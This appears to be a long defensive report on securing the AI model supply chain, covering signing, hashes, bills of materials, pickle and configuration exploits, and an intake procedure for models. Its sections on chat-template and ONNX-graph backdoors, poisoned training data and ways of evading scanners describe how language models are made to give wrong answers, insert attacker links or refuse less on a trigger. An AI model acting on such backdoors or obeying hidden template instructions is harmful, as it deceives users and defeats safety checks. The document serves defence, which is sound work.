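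Since June 2026, Hugging Face has let publishers upload models from automated build systems without storing a long-lived access key in those systems. An attacker who breaks into one therefore can't steal a permanent key and use it to upload files under the publisher's name. This makes genuine accounts more secure, but it does not stop anyone from registering an abandoned name.

Users can protect themselves from name reuse by pinning a revision, which means requesting one exact version by its identifier. The attacker's new repository does not contain that version, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model. Saraf and Balassiano also advise organisations to keep their own copy of an important model after checking it, and to search their code for old model names, which can turn up in unexpected places such as default settings and example notebooks.

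### A ranking of model sources

The defence clause's order of preference can be adapted to models, with one major change. The source of the hash matters more than the source of the file. A broker's chip may be genuine, but the buyer needs laboratory tests to gain confidence in it. A stranger's copy of a checkpoint is easier to check, because if every file's hash matches the maker's, the copy is as good as the original.

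| Source, from most to least preferred | Main risk | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's website, or the hub account it links to | A stolen account, or a backdoor from the maker's own training | Record the exact version and hashes, and keep a copy |
| An official mirror or a cloud catalogue | The operator may fetch files from an account that the maker no longer controls | Find out where the files come from and compare their hashes with the maker's |
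| A supposedly unaltered copy from anyone else | Someone may have changed it | Accept it only if every file matches the maker's hash |
| An altered version from a publisher that the buyer has vetted | Mistakes or hidden changes | Compare the weights with the original, inspect all other files and test the model's behaviour |
| An altered version from an unknown account | Malicious code or a backdoor | Use it only if there is no alternative, test it in isolation and tell the customer |
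| A name whose owner has disappeared or changed | A stranger may now control it | Stop using the name until the maker confirms its current account |

The first three rows correspond roughly to the clause's first step. A volunteer who publishes exact copies resembles a supplier that buys only from the maker, except that the buyer can confirm that each file is an exact copy. The fourth row corresponds to a contractor-approved supplier. Before approving a publisher of quantized models, a buyer could ask whether the publisher has a known identity outside the hub, has explained how it made the files, and has a record of correcting mistakes. Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks because it is easy to inflate, as someone did for the fake OpenAI privacy filter.

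Following this order would have prevented most of the attacks that researchers found on Hugging Face in 2026, because none of the malicious models came from the account of the maker whose model it imitated or altered. But these are only the attacks researchers detected. The order offers much less protection against an attacker who controls a maker's account or has poisoned the maker's training data, because the maker's hashes would then match the trojaned model.

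### Contracts, liability and traceability

An authorized distributor is trustworthy partly because its contracts let the maker end the arrangement and the buyer demand compensation. Its records also show where each batch of parts came from. A defence contractor that uses an independent distributor takes on responsibility for the parts' authenticity, and under defence procurement rules it generally cannot charge the government for replacing a counterfeit.

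A typical hub account carries few of these obligations. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone aged 13 or over can open an account. Users promise that what they post is not misleading, but downloading it is "at your own risk". Hugging Face provides its service without a warranty and limits its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service. The limit does not cover fraud, gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, a summary from May 2026, still lists a cap tied to 12 months' fees.

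A company that unknowingly installs a trojaned model from a free account might have a claim against the uploader, but no practical way to identify or sue them. Cloud customers are better placed because they have a contract with an established company, though they need to check whether the contract covers third-party models. Traceability is also weaker, because a hub can record which account uploaded a file and when, but not what happened to the weights before that.

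The defence clause does not fill this gap, because it defines an electronic part as an integrated circuit, a discrete component such as a transistor, or a circuit assembly, which excludes a downloaded model. The clause therefore does not require a contractor that builds a model into a military product to get the model from its maker, test a copy from elsewhere or tell the government where it came from. The wider overhaul of federal purchasing could provide a place for such duties. *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes a proposal of 23 June to reorganise the government's security and supply chain requirements.

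In the meantime, buyers can write similar duties into their own contracts. A hospital could require its AI supplier to name the original publisher and exact version of every model in a product, accept responsibility for any altered version it uses, and give notice before any substitution. The supplier could then demand the same from its own contractors. The supplier would have much less leverage over a volunteer who gives models away, and might have to check those models itself.

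## Verifying signatures, hashes and records of origin

After choosing a publisher, a buyer still has to check that the files they received are the ones the publisher released. A matching hash can show this, but only if the expected hash came from a trustworthy source. With a digital signature, the holder of a particular key or identity vouches cryptographically for specific hashes, so the buyer can check the files without trusting the hub that stored them.

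A hash published beside the download link can reveal a damaged download, but it is weak evidence against substitution because anyone who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. The hash is more useful if the buyer gets it from a separate source, such as the maker's website when the file comes from a hub, or the buyer's records of an earlier download.

### How model signing works

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free signing tool in April 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described the file format two months later. The process has five steps:

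1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units that the model reads) as well as the weights.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, either with a private key of its own or through Sigstore, a free signing service. A Sigstore user logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and receives a certificate that links the account to a temporary key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
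4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log. Buyers can then check the signature after the certificate expires, and a publisher who watches the log can spot releases that it did not authorise. Publishers who use their own keys can skip this step.
5. On arrival, the buyer's software checks the signature on the manifest, computes the hashes of the files again and compares them with the list. Every listed file must match.

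The signature sits in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

A toy model has two files. The weights file contains only the letters "abc", and the chat template contains only the word "hello". After the publisher signs both files, an attacker changes "hello" to "Hello". The table gives the first eight of the 64 characters in each file's SHA-256 hash.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on arrival | Result |
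|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | ba7816bf | ba7816bf | Match |
| Chat template | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 | Verification fails |

Changing one byte of a file, even a 140-gigabyte checkpoint, produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original. An attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but the publisher's signature would then no longer match the manifest. The attacker could also re-sign the altered manifest, but the resulting valid signature would be the attacker's, not the publisher's.

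Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the findings affect model signatures.

### Which identity and which version to expect

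Because anyone can make a valid signature, the buyer has to know whose signature to expect. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the buyer to enter the signer's identity and the login service that confirmed it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises buyers to check the signer against a list of approved identities before they check the files.

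A buyer can learn the right identity in several ways. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of sites that distribute software packages, lists three from SLSA, a framework for securing the way software is built. The producer can announce the identity, the project can state it in its source code, or the buyer can record the identity that came with the first release and expect the same one on later releases. The last method, called trust on first use, fails if the first download was already a fake, but it can expose a later takeover. For example, an attacker who registered DentalAI's abandoned account name could upload a model under that name but could not normally sign it with DentalAI's old identity. But if DentalAI had also let its web domain lapse, the attacker might be able to register the domain, receive the company's email and log in to the signing service as DentalAI.

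Publishers who use their own keys have to get a certificate to their customers safely. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the certificate from NVIDIA's own server. If a customer fetches a new copy with every model, an intruder on that server could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Taking a hash from the download page carries the same risk. It is safer to save the certificate once and confirm it through a separate channel. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the verification tool, because attackers publish fake software packages under similar names.

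A valid signature doesn't show that a model is the version the buyer tested. A publisher can sign a new version that behaves differently, and an attacker who controls the download can supply an old signed version with a known flaw. Both would pass the signature check, so the buyer also needs to pin the download to one exact revision. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), for example, identifies the Qwen2.5 checkpoint in one of its experiments as revision 989aa79. A label such as "main" or "latest" isn't enough, because the publisher can later point it at different files, as the owner of the Mir2k account did.

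### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature helps a buyer confirm that nobody has changed the files and that the named party published them, but not that the model behaves well.

Suppose an attacker poisons web pages that a laboratory uses to train a coding assistant, causing the model to leave a security hole in any program it writes for a particular bank. The laboratory doesn't know this when it hashes the finished weights, signs the manifest and records the signature in the public log. Verification correctly succeeds for every customer, because each has exactly the files that the laboratory released, but those files contain the backdoor.

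Google (2025) says that users can trust a signed model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". The case of the coding assistant shows that even this condition is too weak, since the training data was enough to compromise the model without anyone breaking into the laboratory's computers.

Publishers can also sign claims about a model's behaviour, such as its score on a safety test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the trojaned assistant would probably earn the same score as a clean one because the test would lack the trigger. CoSAI sees accountability as the benefit of such claims, since a buyer who discovers that one was false can stop trusting the publisher who signed it.

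A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. If a publisher signs only on the day of release, an insider could have altered the weights after training, and the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and adding a second signature at publication. Buyers should verify the files on arrival and again just before loading them, in case someone has changed them in storage. These checks don't help customers who use a model over a network. They would need the service to sign its responses instead.

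A signature covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other supporting files, which publishers often change or add after signing the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it when the model runs would prevent that attack. The buyer should also reject any file the manifest doesn't list, because an attacker could otherwise add a malicious script without changing a signed file.

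### Signed originals and unsigned conversions

Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized copies made by a third party. The original publisher's signature doesn't cover such a copy, because quantization produces a new file with a new hash. The third party can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest one can put an equally valid signature on a backdoored file.

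A better check is to repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare the results. Software projects already do this with their builds, and in continuous tests, independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96 percent of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system byte for byte. Liu and Tsai looked for the information needed to repeat the conversion in the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything a buyer would need. The original weights and any calibration data were available, at least in principle, for 148 of them. Nineteen model cards named the version of the quantization software, but none stated the compiler or the type of processor used.

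Those details matter because computers round numbers in different ways. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36. The product is 1.3653, so the answer is 0.01 if the computer rounds to 1.37 before subtracting, but 0.0053 if it rounds only at the end. Real processors keep far more digits but also differ in when they round, and quantization software uses such calculations to choose the scale for each block of weights. Two honest people can therefore quantize the same original and get slightly different files, so a buyer who finds a mismatch can't tell whether anyone has tampered with the copy.

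Little information is missing. For one Qwen3.5 model, the details on the model card let Liu and Tsai reproduce 260 of the 335 weight tables in the published 4-bit file. They reproduced all 335 after reading each table's precision from the file itself. The same approach reproduced seven of the eight files they tried from four Qwen models. For the 4-bit files, one compiler setting removed the rounding differences between the processors they tested, with no measurable loss of quality. The buyer still needs the quantizer's exact calibration data, because Liu and Tsai got different values when they tried to recompute it.

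A successful match would show that the quantizer was honest, but the original could still be unsafe. Liu and Tsai's guarantee also excludes attacks in which someone designs the full-precision weights to cause harm after honest quantization.

### Bills of materials and build records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components. The two main machine-readable formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have begun to include fields for AI. On 12 May 2026, the G7 (2026) published its first guidance on what an SBOM for an AI system should contain, with the US cybersecurity agency CISA among the participants. The guidance adds AI elements to the ordinary SBOM list, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July.

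According to Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, an AI bill of materials covers models and their versions, training and fine-tuning datasets, software, and outside services. The G7 guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

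Bills of materials are most useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers discover that a public dataset contains poisoned data, a hospital with a bill of materials for every product can search for the dataset's name and find the affected models within minutes. But a supplier can leave out an embarrassing component, and Foley warns that a vendor's own statement may not be an independently verifiable record.

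The lists that software generates automatically often lack detail. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. All had the basic structure that CycloneDX requires, but information on limitations and responsible use was often weak or missing. Even a complete list could be false, because the software takes its information from the model's own page. It would have described the fake Privacy Filter repository using details from a model card that the attacker had copied from OpenAI.

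A build record describes how someone made a model rather than what it contains. In-toto is a system for recording each step. A project's owner names the people or machines allowed to carry out each step, and they sign the hashes of the files that went in and came out. If the data-cleaning step produced a dataset with one hash and the training step used a dataset with another, someone changed the data in between. SLSA sets out what a build record should contain and how well the build system should protect it from tampering. The developer ralphbean explains in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that OMS signatures, SLSA records and bills of materials can all use in-toto's format, so a buyer's software could check them together.

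A build record is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. A publisher who controls that system could invent the steps, and most buyers could not afford to repeat a large training run to check them. Erfan and colleagues describe two systems meant to reduce this dependence on the publisher. AIBoMGen signs a bill of materials during training. Atlas also uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Such hardware could show that a particular program trained the model on a dataset with a particular hash, but every hash would still match if the dataset was poisoned before the first step.

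### Forged certificates and DNA marks

The nearest equivalent in electronics is the certificate of conformance, a seller's written statement that a part meets its specification. Sellers often supply it with documents that trace the part back to its maker, and both are easy to forge. *California Resident Steve H.S. Kim Sentenced*, a 2024 announcement by federal prosecutors in northern California, describes how Kim sold the Defense Logistics Agency more than $3.5 million of fan assemblies that were counterfeit, used or surplus. When the agency asked about their origin, he sent tracing documents that he had made himself, often signed under a false identity. Some of the fans went into, or were meant for, equipment on a nuclear submarine and a surface-to-air missile system.

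A digital signature would have made one part of this fraud harder. A forger can move a genuine certificate from a good batch of parts to a bad one, but a signature verifies only the files whose hashes the publisher signed. The false identity would still have fooled a buyer who accepted a valid signature from anyone.

The Defense Logistics Agency also tried to attach proof of origin to the part itself. From November 2012, it required suppliers to use plant DNA from a single company, Applied DNA Sciences, to mark the microcircuits they sold to the agency. Each supplier had its own DNA mark, which a laboratory could identify from a swab. The agency's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) reports that an independent laboratory tried and failed to defeat the mark, but acknowledges that marking was "not the single cure for the counterfeit problem".

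Many authorized suppliers refused to mark parts that they already knew were genuine. A Rochester Electronics director interviewed in *DNA marking of ICs still causing discontent* (McHale, 2015) said the agency had bought 80 percent of these parts from authorized suppliers before the rule and was soon buying 80 percent from brokers, at twice the cost. Rochester competes with those brokers, so its figures may be biased, but the agency did stop requiring suppliers to apply the mark in December 2014 and began marking the chips in its own laboratory. Circuits Assembly reported that the agency expected this change to cut costs and bring more suppliers back.

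This weakened the mark as evidence of origin. A mark that the buyer applies on arrival can show that a chip passed through the buyer's laboratory, but not where it had been before. Another supplier told McHale that the agency put the same DNA on every part, regardless of who had sold it. The agency may have changed this since, because it now lists tracing each chip to its vendor as a purpose of the scheme.

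Applied DNA closed its tagging business in February 2025. SecuringIndustry's *Applied DNA abandons DNA authentication business* reports that sales never grew much, partly because customers needed special readers. That November, the company announced that it would rename itself BNB Plus and focus on holding cryptocurrency. In April 2026, the Defense Logistics Agency's *Microcircuit Traceability & Counterfeit Mitigation* (2026) asked companies to propose new or alternative ways to trace chips.

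Model signing avoids some of these problems. The software is free, buyers need no special equipment, and the standard doesn't depend on one company's key or product. But like a DNA mark, a signature provides no evidence of what happened before someone applied it. If a hub signs a model during upload, the buyer learns which account uploaded it but not where the uploader got the weights.

### Who signs models and who checks

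Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, which it calls the first major model hub to offer signatures. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge on model pages, including one for Meta's Llama 3.1. Customers verify the files with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature is evidence that they have the copy NVIDIA released. They have to rely on NVIDIA for assurance that the Llama model came from Meta.

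OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype tested by Google's hub Kaggle that automatically signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload, verifies the signature and displays the result. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, signs its models on Hugging Face, according to Maloney and Parikh's announcement on the company's blog. There seems to be no published count of signed models across the large hubs. Buyers should expect to verify signatures themselves, even where a hub displays a badge.

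Signing rates for ordinary software give some idea of how far voluntary signing is likely to spread. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 percent of 5.87 billion commits (recorded changes to source code). Only 0.02 percent of the signed commits used Sigstore or similar certificates, though Sigstore is more common for finished software packages. In a smaller sample, *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 33 percent of commits. The figure fell to under 10 percent after the researchers excluded bots and changes made through GitHub's website, which GitHub signs automatically. Model hubs would probably get more files signed by automating signing than by asking each volunteer to learn a new tool.

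Signing is less developed for datasets than for models. An OMS manifest can include dataset files, but when the signing tool came out in April 2025, its developers listed dataset signatures as future work. For an unsigned model or dataset, a buyer can pin the revision, record every hash and ask the publisher to confirm them through a channel outside the hub.

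## Inspecting model files without running them

An inspector who receives a suspect chip usually starts by checking its markings and leads under a microscope, then X-rays it to see whether the silicon and the fine wires around it have the expected size and layout. Neither test requires switching the chip on. A buyer can likewise inspect a downloaded model by reading its files as data before any program loads them.

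This practice transfers well from electronics for defects in the files packaged with the weights, because malicious code or an altered chat template can be read whether or not the trigger is present. Model inspectors also have some advantages over electronics inspectors, since software can examine every byte and a good copy is often free to download for comparison. But reading the files doesn't show how the weights will behave, just as an X-ray doesn't show what a circuit will do, and a backdoor trained into the weights looks like any other set of numbers.

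### Pickle files

Many checkpoints use pickle, Python's general-purpose format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python runs in order when it loads the file. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call it. Checkpoints use these instructions to rebuild the model's tables of weights, but an attacker can also use them to run commands on the computer.

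*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3 percent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found them in 44.9 percent of popular repositories in March 2025, but that count included older models. Choosing a model in a safer format doesn't always avoid pickle. *PickleBall* also found fine-tunes of Llama 4 and Qwen3 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. An inspector who looked only at the weights would miss that file.

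Pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them. Most compare the function names with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. Function names don't reliably show whether a file is malicious, however, because attackers and honest developers use some of the same functions. Many ordinary image-recognition models, for example, call getattr, which looks up part of an object and can also help an attacker. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 files in the sample "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious.

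They then compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner managed to read, so they overstate the performance of PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses. All three existing scanners failed to read the same seven attack files, which had unusual packaging, although the targeted software would have opened them. A buyer should therefore count an incomplete scan as a failure. ReversingLabs reports that attackers on the hub have exploited a related weakness, PickleScan's failure to properly scan deliberately broken pickle files. These files can still carry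 out an attack, because Python may run a command near the start of the file before it reaches the broken part.

DITTO works out what the instructions would do and passes the relevant steps to a language model, which judges whether they look like normal loading. This takes about 4.2 seconds per file, while the others take a quarter of a second or less. DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious files, which were demonstrations that did no real damage. DITTO's results may be somewhat optimistic, because its developers also built the test set and invented two of the attacks in it.

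Another approach is to let the file load but restrict the functions it can use. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a "weights-only" mode that allows only a short list of functions and has been the default since version 2.6. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious files but also refused 95 of 252 harmless ones. PickleBall, a loader they built, works out which functions each model library needs. It also blocked every malicious file, and it refused 51 of the harmless ones. ModelScan missed nine of the malicious files.

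These refusals weaken the protection because developers want their models to load. The text-analysis library flair, for example, turned weights-only mode off in its loading function. A buyer who relies on PyTorch's default needs to check that no other library has changed it.

### Safetensors and surplus bytes

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. The file starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor (a table of numbers). The numbers follow the header. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker's code cannot run when the file is opened. Independent auditors have reviewed its security.

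The loader also checks that the tensors fill the data section exactly, with no gaps or leftover bytes. Suppose the header lists a single 4-by-4 table of 16-bit numbers, which needs 32 bytes. If 40 bytes follow the header, the loader rejects the file. An attacker therefore can't just append a program to the file, but they could declare the extra bytes as another tensor. An inspector should therefore also compare the tensor names and shapes in the header with those the model's design requires.

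GGUF files also store numbers and descriptions, but they can carry extra data after the last tensor, as the Mir2k models did. An inspector can find this extra data by calculating where the last tensor should end. In one common 4-bit format, every 32 weights take up 18 bytes, so a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes up 9,437,184 bytes. If the last tensor starts at byte 4,500,000,000, it should end at byte 4,509,437,184, apart from a few bytes of padding. If the file continues for another 11 million bytes, it contains extra data.

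Neither format guarantees anything about the model's behaviour. A trojaned model saved as safetensors will load without running malicious code, but its backdoor will still work.

### Python files supplied with a model

When a user loads a model with trust_remote_code enabled, Hugging Face's Transformers library runs the publisher's Python files with the same access to the computer as the user's own programs.

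*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) looked for such code on five model hubs. The study found it in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74 percent), 3.2 percent of those on OpenCSG and 4.65 percent of those on ModelScope. Every repository on two small hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, relied on it.

The researchers found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files they had collected could run while a model loaded. They scanned these files with several security tools, including four model checkers and virus scanners (ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit). Those four found nothing in the code that runs on loading, but this is weak evidence of safety because they mainly examine saved model files, not Python source code. A clean result on a hub may therefore be no evidence that the Python files are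 safe, as with the fake Qwen2 models that installed a cryptocurrency miner.

General code checkers produced many warnings, but few would help a buyer spot an attack. One of them, Bandit, flagged 7.7 percent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, yet 78 percent of its warnings were about assert statements, which are common and mostly harmless. YARA, which searches for known malware patterns, found matches in 7 percent, but most were for a 3D graphics format.

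Reading the code is more useful, and it is often practical because repositories averaged fewer than two files that could run on loading. An inspector should look for network connections, commands sent to the operating system, access to passwords, and text that the program decodes before running it. The configuration can also point to code in a different repository, which the inspector has to read as well. A subtle attack could still get past a careful reader, so a version of the model that Transformers supports without custom code is better, if there is one.

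Buyers can't rely on model hubs to limit the damage from malicious code. Siddiq and colleagues found that as of October 2025, only Hugging Face had documented automatic security scanning, and none of the five hubs they studied fully isolated custom code while a model loaded. They also read more than 600 developer discussions and found that many users thought trust_remote_code only allowed a model's descriptive data to load.

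### Configuration files and CVE-2026-4372

A model's configuration file, usually config.json, lists details such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. It should contain only data, but in 2026 researchers found that it could make the Transformers library run untrusted code even with trust_remote_code turned off.

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains the flaw, CVE-2026-4372. Transformers copied every field in the configuration into its own settings, including a private one called `_attn_implementation_internal`. That setting could name a package on Hugging Face containing faster code for part of the model. If an attacker's configuration named the attacker's package, the library downloaded and ran it without a warning, then loaded the model normally.

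The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), rates the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto lists only versions 4.56.0 through the last 5.2 release, and only on computers that also had the optional kernels package. Pluto's account is probably more accurate, because it identifies the release that introduced the vulnerable code.

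The likely number of victims is also much smaller because the attack depends on the optional kernels package. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions over 27 weeks, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels. The kernels figure is a better guide to exposure, though it counts downloads, not computers. A CISA assessment added to the record on 26 May listed no exploitation.

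Hugging Face released version 5.3.0 on 4 March. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the update stops configuration files from reaching the vulnerable code and asks users for consent before loading untrusted packages of this kind. MITRE's record did not appear until 24 May. Pluto found that vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly installations nearly three months after the fix.

An inspector should search every configuration file for `_attn_implementation_internal`, including files already stored on the company's computers. Transformers removes this field when it saves a configuration, so an honest publisher has little reason to include it. But this search would miss attacks that use other fields. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another flaw, in Transformers 5.2.0, that affected an image-matching model called LightGlue. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-5241*, Transformers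 read the `trust_remote_code` setting from the untrusted configuration, so an attacker could turn it on. Comparing the whole file with the publisher's original would reveal either change, even if nobody yet knew the field was dangerous.

### Chat templates

The chat templates in the timdedid models contained hidden instructions for AI agents. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a template works as a backdoor on 18 models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They changed only the templates, not the weights.

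In one experiment, the trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers tested a clean and a poisoned template, each with and without the trigger, on 500 factual questions per combination. With the clean template and no trigger, the models answered 90 percent correctly on average. Either the trigger or the poisoned template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, but together they reduced it to 15 percent. The wrong answers were fluent and close enough to the truth to be convincing. One answer was that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when he wanted him to become a priest.

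In another experiment, the template told the models to include an attacker's web address. They did so about 90 percent of the time when the address was in plain view, 81 percent when it was in a hidden comment and 67 percent when it was in coded form. The researchers repeated their tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four popular programs for running models. Success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average, so a buyer gains little protection by switching programs.

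Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face. The hub's scans for malware and unsafe pickle files, along with those from Protect AI and JFrog, raised no warnings. The published evidence is a screenshot of one completed scan, but the result is unsurprising because none of these scanners checked ordinary template text for suspicious instructions. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

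The most reliable check is to extract the template and compare it line by line with the one from the model's original publisher. Comparing the templates' output on a few sample conversations is much weaker, because a poisoned template produces the same text as the clean one until the trigger appears. The extra lines may be easy to overlook without a diff tool, since the attack in the experiments added fewer than ten lines to templates that could be hundreds of lines long.

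Many differences are innocent, since companies edit templates to add their own instructions or safety rules. Fogel and colleagues warn that treating every change as an attack would produce too many false alarms across a whole hub. A buyer with one model can read the changed lines. Checking a whole hub may also take less work than expected, because the roughly 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a survey that looked for templates departing from common patterns.

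If there is no original to compare against, an inspector can look for a conditional that adds a system instruction when the user's message contains particular words. A scanner using this rule would have flagged both poisoned files the researchers examined, but an attacker could evade it by disguising the words or splitting the conditional into several parts.

### The computation graph in ONNX

Safetensors and GGUF files rely on separate software to define how the weights are used. An ONNX file also contains a computation graph, which lists the operations to perform and their order. An attacker can add a backdoor to the graph without changing the existing weights, so comparing only those weights would not reveal it.

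*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) made such a change to Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. When a secret phrase appeared, the added operations made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The share of harmful test requests that succeeded rose from zero to 62 percent for Phi-3 and 70 percent for Llama. Response time increased by 1.2 percent, or about 5 milliseconds, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

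However, the added operations are visible in the graph. Schulz and colleagues recommend recording a hash of the trusted graph and checking later copies against it. Adding operations would also change a hash of the complete file, so their statement that traditional checksums are ineffective applies only to checksums of the weights.

Legitimate optimization software also rewrites graphs, so a mismatch does not prove an attack. A buyer can export a fresh graph from the original publisher's weights, using the same software version and settings, and investigate every operation that appears only in the supplied file. Schulz and colleagues describe disguising the condition as matrix multiplication, which language models use constantly, so looking only for "if" operations would be unsafe.

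### Data hidden in the weights

Attackers can also get malware past a scanner without changing the model's answers by hiding it in the least significant bits of the weights. A 32-bit weight uses 23 bits for its fraction, and changing the last of them in a weight near 1 alters its value by about 0.0000001. The lowest 16 bits of 100 million weights can hold 200 megabytes. The hidden data can't run by itself, so an attacker also needs a program on the victim's computer to extract it.

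The lowest bits of a model's weights often look random even in an untampered model, so overwriting them is more dependable than trying to recognise hidden data by eye. *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two text models and two image models, with a 134-kilobyte malicious script and a 9-megabyte malicious program as the hidden data. The method replaced the lowest 19 bits of the targeted weights with a fixed sequence unrelated to the hidden data. Before cleaning, an attacker could recover essentially every hidden bit. Afterwards, only about half the recovered bits were correct, the same as guessing, even when the attacker had stored repeated copies or used error-correcting codes. The models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and cleaning a checkpoint took 54 milliseconds.

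The method works because it overwrites every bit in the chosen range. A simpler fixed pattern was about as effective. Converting the weights to 8 bits and back also reduced recovery of the hidden data to chance. Random bit flips barely helped because they left most of the data intact.

Foundjem and colleagues tested only 32-bit models with between 86 million and 125 million weights, which are tiny compared with current language models. Many current models also use 16-bit numbers, so they don't have 19 low-order bits to spare. Data hidden in higher bits would survive cleaning. Cleaning a model also changes its hash and invalidates the publisher's signature, so a buyer whose file already matches the publisher's has little reason to clean it.

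### A procedure for incoming models

1. **Isolate the files.** Download one exact revision to a machine or container that holds no passwords and can't reach the company's network. Disconnect it from the internet before opening anything. Don't run installation instructions from the model card, which is how the fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found got its malware onto victims' computers.

2. **List every file.** Record each file's name, size and hash, and compare the list with the signed manifest if there is one. Identify formats from the contents, because a pickle file can have almost any extension. Check that the weights are present and about the right size for the model.

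3. **Reject unsafe formats.** Use safetensors or GGUF where possible, and delete any pickle copies so that software can't load them by mistake. If a necessary model exists only as pickle, scan it with at least two tools and convert it in isolation using weights-only mode. Reject Python files that the model doesn't need, and read any that remain.

4. **Compare the supporting files with the publisher's originals.** Extract the template from inside a GGUF file and compare it, the configuration and the tokenizer files line by line with the originals. Do the same with the graph in an ONNX file. For a fine-tune, start with the base model's files and ask the publisher to explain the differences. A difference that nobody can explain is a reason to stop.

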